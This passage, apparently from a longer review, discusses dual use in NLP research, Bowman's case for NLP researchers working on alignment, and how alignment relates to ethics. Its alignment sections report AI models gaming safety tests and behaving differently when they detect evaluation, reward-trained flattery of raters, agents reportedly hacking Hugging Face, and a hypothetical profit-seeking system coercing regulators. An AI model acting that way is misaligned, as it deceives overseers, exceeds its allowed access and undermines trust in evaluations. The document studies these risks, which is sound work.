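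A funding call can also make it harder for researchers to claim that they did not foresee a harmful use. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, searched 7,187 documents from the US Defense Department's calls for research proposals and read a selection closely. One fellowship defined basic research as work with no specific application in mind, then required a connection to national security. Another call, for research on sensing with lasers, mentioned the targeting of field artillery. Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic" lets researchers avoid thinking about such uses. Grant-holders may not end up doing what the department hoped for, but those who answered the laser call can hardly claim that they did not foresee a use in artillery.

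Military use isn't always misuse. An army may translate intercepted calls to stop a massacre or to plan one. When researchers work openly on air combat, the harm is foreseeable, and the remaining question is whether the fighting is justified, which expertise in NLP doesn't help much to answer.

### A survey and a checklist

For *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) asked NLP researchers and practitioners what they thought about dual use and what they did about it. They advertised an anonymous 23-question online form on Twitter, Reddit and mailing lists from April to June 2022. They kept only the 48 complete responses out of 256, and most of the other participants had answered little beyond the opening questions about themselves. Nearly two-thirds of the 48 worked in universities, and all but a few lived in Europe or North America.

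In a survey of 48 language-technology researchers, 77% said dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse, respondents most often said they did nothing (31.8%) or chose tasks that seemed safe (22.7%). Only 37.5% felt positive about the support they got from their institutions. Even with a random sample of this size, the 77% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and this sample was not random, since people who care about misuse were more likely to finish the form. The gap between concern and action is more informative, because it appeared even among respondents who were probably more conscientious than their colleagues. In a larger survey that year, 59% said it was unethical to build easily misusable systems.

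Kaffee and colleagues then defined dual use more narrowly than Hovy and Spruit had, as the malicious reuse of work that was developed without harmful intent. Their definition leaves out accidental harms, such as gender bias in machine translation, and tasks whose main use is harmful, for which they cite Leins and colleagues. It covers "violence" but not "sanction", which is roughly harm that those in power regard as justified. Read literally, this excludes a government that uses a program to find dissidents and jails them under its own laws, which is one of the main things people worry about.

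Their checklist does cover misuse. Authors would state whether they had described the intended use of their work, and whether anyone could use it for surveillance, for military purposes, or to harm, oppress or manipulate people. They would also state whether they had used available resources to limit misuse, whether their institution had trained them in the subject, and whether its ethics board had reviewed and approved the work for dual use. Some universities provide such training. *Practising responsibility* (Nissim, Patti and Savoldi, 2025) describes a course on ethics in NLP, first taught at Groningen in 2021/22, that includes dual use and misuse by third parties.

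The checklist's weakness is that an honest author will often have to answer yes. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* for research on attacking and defending language systems, where the answers on military use, oppression and manipulation are typically all yes. The objection applies more widely, since even the shop's email classifier could help a government sort intercepted letters. It would be more useful to ask who would gain from the work, how much easier it would make the harm, and what safer version the authors considered.

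Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on NLP security from 2019 to 2024. They found that 41 did not discuss ethics and 37% mentioned misuse. No paper reported that its authors had warned the makers of a vulnerable system before publication, though many authors had attacked old models or small ones they had trained themselves, where a warning mattered less.

### Objections

There are good reasons to distrust bans on research, but they don't justify ignoring its consequences, since researchers can be free to publish and still deserve criticism for what they publish. One participant in Kaffee and colleagues' survey wrote "Please don't ruin science", and there is a serious argument behind the plea. Nobody knows in advance which knowledge will turn out to be valuable, and anyone with the power to forbid questions may forbid the embarrassing ones. Leins and colleagues describe a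 2019 French law that made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to analyse judges' decisions by algorithm. Researchers in the United States and Australia have analysed court decisions to see whether a defendant's race affected them, and a ban like the French one could protect biased judges from exposure.

Other researchers doubt that anyone can predict misuse. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) reports 23 replies from a special interest group of 400 to 500 members, collected after the ACL's executive board asked its groups about dual use. One respondent called the question "ridiculous", since the possible harms of a hammer or a kitchen sink depend only on how creative you want to get. Van Miltenburg replied that academics are privileged because society pays them to acquire knowledge, so they should consider how their work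 affects society. The respondent is right that a merely imaginable harm creates no responsibility. But some harms are much easier to predict than others. Chen's team, for example, described the use of its own program.

The release of the language model GPT-2 shows how hard it can be to predict misuse. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version, partly for fear of fake propaganda. Many researchers objected, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI then released larger versions over nine months, worked with other organisations to study their effects, and found minimal evidence of misuse. The fear looks premature rather than foolish, since Lent and colleagues cite phishing and automated influence campaigns among the threats that came with later models. When misuse is this hard to predict, releasing a model in stages gives people time to look for harm and has only modest drawbacks,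 though it cannot undo anything once the full model is out.

**Withholding work can also harm people.** Security researchers largely reject secrecy as a defence, because secrets leak and create false confidence. Of the papers that Lent and colleagues examined, 36% came without working code, so defenders would have to rebuild an attack before they could test their systems against it. Attackers often have more time to do this. The argument for publishing is strong when defenders can act on what they learn, as a software company can. It is weaker for trait inference, where the potential victims are ordinary people who don't read conference papers. Publication protects them only if a website or toolmaker acts on it.

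Regulation reduces what researchers have to do about misuse themselves, but they still have to speak up. Many would prefer to leave the problem to regulators, who have a public mandate and can punish the people who do the harm. Kaffee and colleagues cite Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope, who argued in 2009 that governments should prohibit misuse instead of research, partly because no country can enforce a research ban abroad. This is sensible for fraud and phishing, but it does not work when the government is doing the surveillance, as with the Uyghur models. Even a well-meaning regulator depends on researchers to explain what a new method can do.

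### Who has the standing to decide

Leins and colleagues titled one section of their paper "Who Decides Who Decides?" and did not claim to have an answer. They compared NLP with virology. After the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier found a way to make bird flu spread between ferrets, the Dutch government required an export licence before publication, which it eventually granted. NLP had no similar requirement. Leins and colleagues thought algorithms were unlikely to be fatal, but that is harder to assume now that an intelligence officer has described targeting mistakes caused by bad translations.

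The organisers of EMNLP 2019 had no rule that allowed them to judge the prison-term paper on ethical grounds. EMNLP 2020 reserved the right to reject papers on such grounds, but Leins and colleagues doubted that the ACL should act as ethical gatekeeper or had the resources to do it. They favoured requiring authors to document where new datasets came from. They also considered asking for a risk assessment with every release of code or models, and a plan for managing any risk it revealed.

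Who has standing to decide depends on the decision. Researchers can drop a project without anyone's permission. A conference is entitled to decide what it publishes, and can reasonably refuse a dataset that exposes defendants for no good reason. It has a much weaker claim to decide whether Chinese courts should use sentencing software, because a committee of computer scientists has no authority over courts. China's government has that authority, but it also wants the software. The defendants have the most at stake, but there is no sign that anyone consulted them.

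## The argument that language researchers should work on alignment

A badly aligned AI system could do harm that neither its developers nor its users chose, unlike a profiling program that a government deliberately uses to find dissidents. Samuel Bowman of New York University (NYU) wrote two texts to persuade NLP researchers that this risk was partly their problem. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), he asked colleagues to stop playing down what language models could do. In 2022 he founded the NYU Alignment Research Group and argued in the announcement that more of the field should work on the risks. Bowman led the group until 2024 and now works on technical safety at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

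### Overclaiming and underclaiming

Researchers overclaim when they report that a system can do more than it can. One of Bowman's examples is a 2018 paper in which Hassan and colleagues announced that machine translation had reached human quality, when it was still well short of what most people would mean by that. Bowman thought hype had encouraged the opposite mistake, underclaiming, because researchers had seen one inflated result after another fail to hold up, and some then assumed without testing that the newest systems had the old faults.

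Bowman's evidence came mostly from citations. In 2017, Jia and Liang correctly found that added text fooled reading-comprehension systems, but by 2019 better systems had recovered much of the lost performance. An award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen nevertheless cited the finding as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021. None examined a model newer than summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. The median delay between a model's release and the paper about its faults was nearly three years. Readers of such papers compare the successes of this year's systems with the failures of much older ones. Ten papers is a small sample, but the delay matters more the faster models improve. A paper published today with the same delay would describe models from the end of 2023.

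Other authors cited a philosophical argument as if it were an experimental result. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, if meaning is the relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepted this under that definition. But under the same definition, a program could translate perfectly without access to meaning, so it does not follow that a text-only system will fail at tasks that take place entirely in language. Jang and Lukasiewicz cited the argument to motivate a new training technique, although their model would still have been trained only on text.

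Results from some test sets are also easy to misread because the sets contain only examples that a particular model got wrong. The shop's email classifier got 846 of 1,000 emails right. On a test set of the other 154, it would score 0%, and similar classifiers would do badly too, though none of them had changed. Talmor and colleagues cited results from a test of this type to support the claim that language models ignore negation. In 2022, Bowman wrote that ten minutes with a publicly available model should be enough to refute such claims.

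Researchers may understate what existing models can do out of self-interest rather than in reaction to hype, because a new method looks better when the existing ones look bad. The developers of Delphi, a 2021 model that makes moral judgments, contrasted its accuracy of over 90% with 52% for GPT-3 working without examples, though GPT-3 got about 84% when given a few. Bowman has conceded that blaming hype was too charitable to some authors. If competition is the cause, appeals to balance will achieve little, and reviewers will have to insist on fair comparisons.

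Underclaiming can do harm by damaging researchers' credibility. Suppose a company uses a program to screen job applications, and it saves the staff weeks of work. A researcher tells the manager that the program does not understand language and that it discriminates against women. The manager can see that the program does its job, decides that the researcher is exaggerating, and ignores the true complaint about discrimination. Underclaiming also harms readiness, because governments will not prepare for the effects of systems that experts say do not work. Bowman offered no data on how managers react, so the argument rests on plausibility, although it is a good one. The same argument counts equally against exaggerating the dangers.

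He proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. He deliberately proposed no matching rule for successes. Developers try to preserve a model's successes and fix its failures in the next version, so reports of failures go out of date faster. The rule adds only a sentence or two to each paper and is worth adopting whatever one thinks about the risk of catastrophe.

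### From credibility to catastrophe

The 2021 paper also summarised why some researchers feared advanced AI. The companies or governments that control it could become too powerful for anyone to hold to account. Training could give a system a slightly wrong objective, with serious results once the system is capable enough. A system with a harmless goal could seek money or computing power because these help with almost any goal. These problems could be hard to notice in a neural network that nobody can interpret. Bowman called none of these arguments conclusive, but said they had survived straightforward attempts to refute them.

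His next step does not depend on the fears being justified. If they are, NLP should shift effort from building larger models to understanding, controlling and testing them. If they are not, NLP researchers could do a lot of good by explaining why, since one foundation alone had already spent over $200 million on the problem and needless regulation might follow. Either way, someone who knows language models has to examine the arguments. This is a strong case for doing so, but not yet for a career in alignment research.

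The 2022 post went further. Its argument has five premises:

1. Progress in language technology is fast and partly accidental.
2. AI systems may come to match people at many important cognitive tasks.
3. Systems that are both capable and opaque may pursue goals that their makers cannot oversee.
4. Few people are working to prevent this.
5. Many of the open problems resemble NLP research.

Fast progress makes alignment urgent, and human-level ability makes the possible harm large. Without adequate oversight, a useful system could become dangerous even if nobody intended it. Because few people work on alignment, one more could make a noticeable difference, and that person might be an NLP researcher because the work resembles NLP.

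The argument also assumes that alignment research would reduce the danger. Bowman saw only two options. One was to stop all research that could lead to powerful AI, which he thought would take unprecedented global coordination and surveillance and sacrifice most of the benefits. The other was to make sure that people build it responsibly. This second option requires that researchers find reliable ways to align systems with their operators' goals, that every group capable of building such systems use them, and that societies be able to govern the operators. Alignment research contributes directly only to the first of these requirements, so a dictator could still control a well-aligned system even if the technical work succeeded completely.

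### Fast progress and the fear of hype

Bowman wrote in 2022 that systems had reached human scores on most of the benchmarks researchers had trusted three or four years earlier. Some of the gains were unexpected. GPT-3 was good at learning a task from a few examples and at reasoning in written steps, although nobody had designed it to do either. Companies knew that larger models would be better, but they couldn't predict which abilities would improve.

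Progress has stayed fast. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reported in February that leading systems had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. By the end of the year, agents were often finishing jobs that take a day or more.

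Capability gains have become less accidental, however. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of them to what developers do after pretraining, including training models for specific tasks and letting them use more computing power on each answer. Developers now set out to improve models' mathematics and programming and succeed, though the side effects can still surprise them.

Bowman's forecast of human-level ability was, if anything, too cautious. He thought that another decade or so might bring human-like performance on most aspects of language use, reasoning and planning. As an example of a system with serious economic effects, he described one that could write a large software module from a specification alone. Agents could do that four years later. Leading systems still had odd weaknesses in early 2026, including trouble counting objects in a picture, reasoning about physical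 space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks. But the premise concerns many important tasks, so a few gaps do not refute it.

Some critics think that warnings about powerful AI serve as advertising, because describing AI as able to end civilisation makes it sound worth buying. The warnings do attract attention. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the fear that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that public interest in the risk then surged. Interest grew further when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

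Companies may well profit from this attention, and the public cannot easily tell a sincere warning from a sales pitch. But if academics respond by playing down what the systems can do, then when the companies' claims are true, only the companies will be telling the public. It is better to test the systems and publish the results. This is ordinary work for NLP researchers, and it exposes both exaggerated claims and false reassurance.

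### Goals that developers cannot oversee

Bowman begins his case for this premise by arguing that a system single-mindedly pursuing almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off, since it would then fail. In his toy example, a system told to maximise the profits from a product would do even better by coercing customers and overpowering regulators. To do this undetected, it would need to understand its own situation fairly well, including who operates it and how they think. In 2022 he wrote that models at the time did not show this awareness. He found that potentially reassuring, but it also made the danger harder to study.

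Suppose developers try to make a model truthful by rewarding every answer that human raters mark as true. The raters judge 1,000 answers and have false beliefs about 20 of the questions. A model that always tells the truth earns 980 rewards, while a model that always says what the raters believe earns all 1,000. Only a model that is aware of what the raters believe can do this, so training could push such a model towards flattery. The developers would then conclude from the scores that the flattering model was the more truthful one.

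Bowman's reassurance no longer holds. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone within months from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level. One DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

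A model's awareness that it is being tested does not automatically lead to bad behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled safety-related decisions in OpenAI's tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only when watched. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially improved its results when the description was right and substantially worsened them when it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly, which suggests that some failures were misunderstandings.

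peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, got a more worrying result with a new Anthropic model. The model cheated on 34% of its attempts at one task, but on only 7% when told that the task was part of a test of its behaviour. Its predecessor hardly changed. This was a few days' work, and peralice called it very tentative. It may also fit the OpenAI result, because the added sentence told the model what the test was measuring as well as that it was a test.

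Agents have also misbehaved outside tests. In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, Huo (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, the company from which many NLP researchers download models and datasets. Hiscott and Hendrycks described concern that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour.

None of this proves that any system has a lasting desire for power. An agent that breaks into a computer may be doing it only to finish its task. But Bowman's argument doesn't depend on malice, and a system that gains unauthorized access because it is useful is a small example of what he described. The premise therefore has much better support than it had in 2022, though the chance of a catastrophe remains a matter of judgment.

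### Present harms

Funding, press coverage and conference places are limited, and some researchers fear that talk of catastrophe diverts these resources from people AI is already harming. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) features Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, among the main figures in the wider dispute. She has argued for years that imagined future disasters distract from exploitation and discrimination today.

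There is some evidence for this. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues left these out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, and said that other assessments, such as one by a United Nations panel, would cover broader concerns. Readers lose little if the panel does so thoroughly. The 2026 edition still covers current harms such as scams, blackmail and sexual images made without the subject's consent.

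Bowman replied that more capable systems would make most present harms worse. With enough cheap AI, for example, a government could assign the equivalent of a personal censor to every citizen. *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term* warns fellow alignment researchers that they risk a backlash if they ignore work on present harms, and would benefit from "less parochialism and more friends". A reader objected that many engineers see critics of present-day AI as "annoying scolds", so anyone hoping to influence those engineers should keep a distance from those critics. Keeping a distance may be shrewd, but the engineers' opinion of the critics is no reason to think that discrimination matters less.

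How much is lost when researchers take up alignment depends on what work they give up for it. Dropping a study of dialect bias may hurt somebody, but dropping an attempt to gain half a point on a crowded benchmark probably will not.

### How many people work on the problem

In 2022 Bowman estimated that there were a couple of hundred AI safety researchers, with about 0.1% as much funding as the effort to advance AI. By September 2025 an estimated 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety at organisations known for it, up from about 300 in 2022. About 500 more people worked on policy and other non-technical matters, up from about 100.

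These figures are rough. They leave out several Chinese institutes and many university researchers who study the same problems under another name. They list ten technical researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, though a member of the group estimated that there were eighteen. By contrast, the policy figure includes all 25 people attributed to a Cambridge centre, though perhaps only a quarter of the work there was relevant. The technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate it would now number between 750 and 800 people.

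The effort to make AI safe is still tiny compared with the effort to make it more capable. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and compared the companies' spending on safety roles to a rounding error. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, counted about 1.6 million advertisements for AI development jobs in the United States between 2010 and early 2026. The number of advertisements isn't the number of people employed, and many of those jobs have nothing to do with the most capable systems, but no reasonable correction would make the two efforts close in size.

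The type of person in short supply has changed. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were due to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, and many of these programmes accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. But organisations struggled to find senior researchers to supervise the newcomers. They also wanted experienced managers, security specialists and people who understood both technology and policy. A new doctoral student who switches to alignment now may mostly take a place that another good applicant would have filled, while a professor who can supervise ten students is harder to replace.

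### Work that suits NLP researchers

Bowman called alignment the obvious choice for people with his skills because many of its problems "look like NLP research". His new group planned to study whether a model trained to be truthful on easy questions would stay truthful on hard ones, and how far a model's stated reasoning could differ from what it actually did. It also planned experiments like the one with laypeople and an unreliable medical model. These studies all require researchers to design a test, collect human judgments and compare models, much as the email team did. In *Samuel Bowman*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, he said his group focused on benchmarking, collecting data, human feedback and analyzing results, and not on designing new models.

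More recent priorities partly fit this description. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists evaluating systems, assessing loss-of-control risk, specifying what a system is for, and verifying that it works as specified. NLP researchers have decades of experience with evaluation and with writing instructions precise enough for annotators to follow. The list also includes secure testing facilities, which look more like a job for security engineers.

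Resemblance alone is not enough, because people should also consider their comparative advantage, which depends on what else they could do. Suppose that in five years Ana could produce six useful results on alignment or six on speech recognition for neglected dialects, while Ben could produce one on alignment or four on dialects. Ana is better at both, but the field gives up one dialect result for each alignment result she produces and four for each one Ben produces. If Ana works on alignment and Ben on dialects, the field gets six alignment results and four dialect results. If they swap, it gets one alignment result and six dialect results.

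Many NLP researchers are in Ben's position. Someone who speaks an endangered language, or has spent years earning the trust of its speakers, has a skill that almost nobody else has. But some of Bowman's colleagues are in Ana's position, so the objection limits the argument without defeating it.

### Research that makes matters worse

Alignment research can also speed up the technology it is supposed to make safe. *Key papers in language model safety* gives the example of research on truthfulness. Larger models trained on more data tend to do better on tests of truthfulness, so a researcher who sets out to make a model truthful may only make it more capable.

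Researchers can partly remedy this by measuring both effects. Suppose one method raises a model's truthfulness score from 60 to 70 and its score on general tasks from 50 to 60, while a second raises truthfulness only to 68 and leaves the general score at 50. The second method is probably the better safety research, because developers would have obtained much of the first method's truthfulness gain anyway as their models improved.

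*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* includes the broader charge that people worried about alignment played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so may have brought dangerous systems closer. The writer of that passage was quite uncertain, but suspected a large effect. Bowman recommended all three companies to job-seekers in 2022, although he admitted that some of the labs on his list were plausibly doing some of the most dangerous work. He reasoned that if the labs were hiring people for safety, it was worth making sure those people succeeded.

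This is another version of the argument that the next person would be less careful, and it deserves the same scrutiny. Coxon's resignation shows that some people who join such a company are willing to leave.

The objection matters so much because high stakes magnify mistakes as well as successes. Bowman wrote that even a small risk of global catastrophe warrants a dramatic response. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 1%, and 1,000 extra researchers would reduce it to 0.99%. With eight billion people alive, they would save 800,000 lives on average, or 800 each, which few other careers could match. But if their work hastened dangerous systems and raised the chance to 1.01%, each would cause 800 deaths on average. All these numbers are invented, and whether the work lowers or raises the risk depends on the project, not on the size of the catastrophe. Testing models for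 deception seems much less likely to backfire than making them better at following instructions, which also makes them easier to sell.

### The charge of effective altruism

Bowman expected readers to suspect that he was promoting effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. His answer was "a little, but not really". Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate to effective charities, had inspired him to give to causes unrelated to AI. Through this he met people in the movement, who drew his attention to some of these ideas. But he thought its members had no special claim to the ideas, and that the basic concern deserved attention regardless of the "confusing mess of communities" in its history.

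He is right that an argument does not become false because of who first made it. The five premises also do not depend on the movement's more controversial views about people in the distant future, since the calculation above counts only people alive today. The charge is stronger when it concerns money. Some of the group's funding came from Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety and closely tied to the movement, and Bowman encouraged others to apply to it. A dominant funder can influence which problems look important, even if everyone is sincere. Bowman disclosed the funding, and readers can check the premises themselves.

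### A reason for some, or a duty for all

The premises give some NLP researchers a good reason to work on alignment, mainly those who could do it well, would give up little of value to do it, and can choose projects unlikely to backfire. Bowman claimed little more than this. He encouraged colleagues to look for ways to take the risks into account, and did not accuse those who declined of neglecting a duty.

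This reason implies a duty for the field only if people who helped create a danger should help reduce it, or if a profession committed to the public good must respond when its own subject becomes dangerous. The ACL's code offers some support for these premises in its clauses on avoiding harm and on taking extraordinary care with machine learning. The field could fulfil such a duty without most of its members changing their work, provided that enough people worked on the problem, conferences were willing to publish their research, and the field gave an honest public account of how serious the risk is. Refusing to give that account would be the hardest to justify, because researchers owe the public their assessment even if they conclude that the danger is small.

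The shortage of alignment researchers does not mean that every language researcher has a duty to work on alignment. It counts against such a duty, because the reason to join weakens as more people do. Suppose each doubling of the number of researchers adds the same amount of progress. Then one more person's contribution is inversely proportional to the number already there. If 600 people became 6,000, a newcomer would add a tenth as much as before, and translation, speech recognition and the study of language would have lost 5,400 people.

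The duty not to mislead applies to everyone. Even a linguist who studies only Finnish vowels should try a recent language model before telling a newspaper that such models cannot handle negation.

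## Whether alignment and ethics are one task or two

An NLP researcher may accept that people who helped build language models should help align them. Whether this also commits the researcher to studying how those models treat speakers of minority dialects depends on what "alignment" means, and NLP researchers use the word in several ways.

### What "alignment" means in NLP papers

The word "alignment" used to have a technical meaning unrelated to values. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that aligning two texts meant linking their corresponding parts, such as the words of a Chinese sentence and its English translation. Authors now use the word in at least three other senses.

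Some people use "alignment" to mean that a model follows instructions. A model learns to do this after pretraining, from examples of good answers. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) points out that this training does not by itself separate good requests from bad ones, so the same method can teach a model to write a helpful tutorial or a phishing email.

Others mean that a model's answers match human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They usually assume that

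probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that if A scores one point more than B, about 73% of people should prefer A. The developers then adjust the language model until it produces answers with high scores.

A third group uses "alignment" to mean keeping capable systems in line with human intent, which was Bowman's main concern. A model can be aligned in one of these ways and not in another. The model that writes the phishing email has followed its instructions, and a model that flatters its raters matches their preferences even though its developers wanted it to be truthful.

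Conference organisers often put alignment and ethics under one heading. In its call for a 2026 conference track on alignment, AAAI (2025), an international society for AI research, asked how to control systems that surpass human intelligence in some respects, how to model diverse preferences, and how to involve affected communities in choosing a system's values. Yet it ran a separate track for social impact.

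In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) studied how researchers used the word "alignment" in the ACL's archive. They searched 37,260 abstracts from 2022 to 2025 for terms such as "alignment", "moral" and "preferences", and filtered the results by topic. Three annotators then read 790 titles and abstracts. They found 497 papers about alignment, of which 281 dealt with text and with how AI should behave in society.

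| What the authors treat as alignment | Papers |
|---|---|
| Learning people's preferences and optimising for them | 75 |
| Fitting values, morals or cultural norms | 66 |
| Measuring and reducing bias | 45 |
| Safety constraints, such as refusing harmful requests | 32 |
| Adapting to individual users | 25 |
| Working across languages | 21 |
| Staying factual and consistent in conversation | 17 |

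The annotators also labelled what each paper was trying to align, most often as "underspecified". None of the seven groups is about supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, but the search terms and the focus on social behaviour would have missed much of that research. The 45 papers on bias are better evidence on whether alignment and ethics are one task, because most people in the field would call them ethics work.

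### The empty signifier

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compared "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a word with no fixed meaning that people with different aims can rally around. For example, voters who want opposite things can all support a candidate who promises "change". Hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values, because the phrase does not specify whose values or what to do when they conflict. In Laclau's theory, this vagueness also serves those in power.

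The vagueness has to end when researchers collect data, because somebody must write the raters' instructions and decide whom to hire. Kirk and colleagues want researchers to make two decisions openly. One is whether to ask about quality in general (*broad*) or about named qualities such as honesty (*specific*). The other is whether to give raters a detailed definition (*prescriptive*) or let them use their own (*descriptive*). For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the instructions might be:

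| | Prescriptive | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad** | "Choose the better answer", with ten pages on what makes an answer better | "Choose the answer you prefer" |
| **Specific** | "Choose the safer answer. Any answer that tells a patient with chest pain to wait is unsafe." | "Choose the answer that you find more respectful" |

The second decision determines what disagreement means. If two raters disagree about the chest-pain rule, one of them has probably misread it, and the researchers should try to reduce such errors. But if they disagree about respect, the disagreement is what the researchers wanted to learn about, and averaging the ratings would hide it. PRISM, a later dataset by Kirk and others, preserves this kind of disagreement.

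The proposal would take little effort and prevent a lot of confusion, but it does not determine which choice is right. A company could follow it by stating clearly that it asked only its own staff. The proposal also does little for alignment in Bowman's sense, where the problem is that raters can't tell which answer is correct.

It also has not changed the field much so far, judging by how often the annotators chose "underspecified". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) likewise reports that researchers on value alignment rarely define values and often default to ready-made ones, such as "helpful, honest and harmless". Dönmez and Falenska add the sensible rule that authors who have collected only general preferences should not write "human values" unless they can justify the step from preferences to values.

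### A chatbot that explains blood tests

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used rules to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, from mainstream American English into AAL, then checked whether the models still scored the better answer higher. Every model did worse in AAL, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

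One prompt asked for help interpreting blood test results. When the answers were in mainstream English, a reward model gave the higher score to one that recommended a healthcare professional. When they were in African American Language (AAL), it gave the higher score to one that eagerly offered to review the results. A chatbot trained on these scores could become less careful when it replies in AAL. The translations may account for part of the gap, since AAL speakers rated the naturalness of one translation tool's texts at only 3 out of 5. The results were mixed when the team used human-written texts to test whether the models generally scored AAL lower.

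Suppose a hospital installs such a chatbot and tests it on 1,000 patients' questions about results that called for urgent treatment. The chatbot should tell all of them to call a doctor at once.

| Patient's language | Urgent results | Missed by the chatbot | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream English | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| AAL | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| All | 1,000 | 28 | 2.8% |

An alignment researcher would measure how often the chatbot does what the hospital intends. They would also check whether it tells worried patients what they want to hear, whether nurses without specialist knowledge can catch its mistakes, and whether it behaves the same way in real use as in tests. If the hospital tolerates missing 3% of results, the researcher might approve the chatbot and never notice the 6%.

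An ethics researcher would break the errors down by dialect and find that eight more AAL speakers missed a warning than would have at the other patients' error rate. This researcher would also ask whether patients had agreed to the use of their messages, and which variety of English they wanted in reply. The last question has no obvious answer. The reward models favoured mainstream English even in reply to AAL, which looks like a bias worth removing, but Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers trusted a chatbot that used AAL less than one that used mainstream English.

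The ethics researcher could still miss a failure that affects everyone. If the chatbot detects that it is being tested and behaves more carefully than usual, it might miss 10% of urgent results in real use, in both dialects, and the table would not show it. The alignment researcher could miss a bad intention. If a hospital wanted its chatbot to discourage expensive appointments, a perfectly aligned chatbot would do so.

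The two researchers' work overlaps in the reward model. If AAL speakers helped to write and rate the training answers, and the chatbot then missed only 2% of urgent results in AAL, the dialect gap would disappear and the overall miss rate would fall from 2.8% to 2%. The researchers also need to check each other's remedies. Toxicity detectors are more likely to label AAL posts as offensive, so a filter meant to block abusive messages could block a patient's question about a blood test because it is written in AAL.

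Researchers can therefore accept a duty to work on alignment without accepting one to work on ethics, and vice versa. A researcher who commits to making systems do what their operators intend has made no commitment about whether those intentions are fair, and one who commits to studying unfair treatment need not work on supervising systems that outthink their supervisors. But the duties overlap when researchers say they are matching "human preferences". Those include the preferences of AAL speakers, so a researcher who leaves these speakers out has done alignment badly by its own standard.

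### How far apart the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 216 terms associated with safety or ethics, and had a language model discard irrelevant papers. This left 6,442, a third of them from the ACL's archive. They classed papers with only safety terms, such as "reward hacking", as pure safety, and those with only ethics terms, such as "gender bias", as pure ethics. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, had both kinds of term.

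Roytburg and Miller classified authors in the same way and reported that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. If the pure safety and pure ethics authors had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about 51%, so these authors clearly prefer their own camp. But 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had a mixed record, and the 83.1% figure appears to leave them out. It can be calculated without them from two other figures Roytburg and Miller report: 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations stayed within their camps. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, these rates give 277 among safety authors and 214 among ethics authors, so 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, stayed within one camp.

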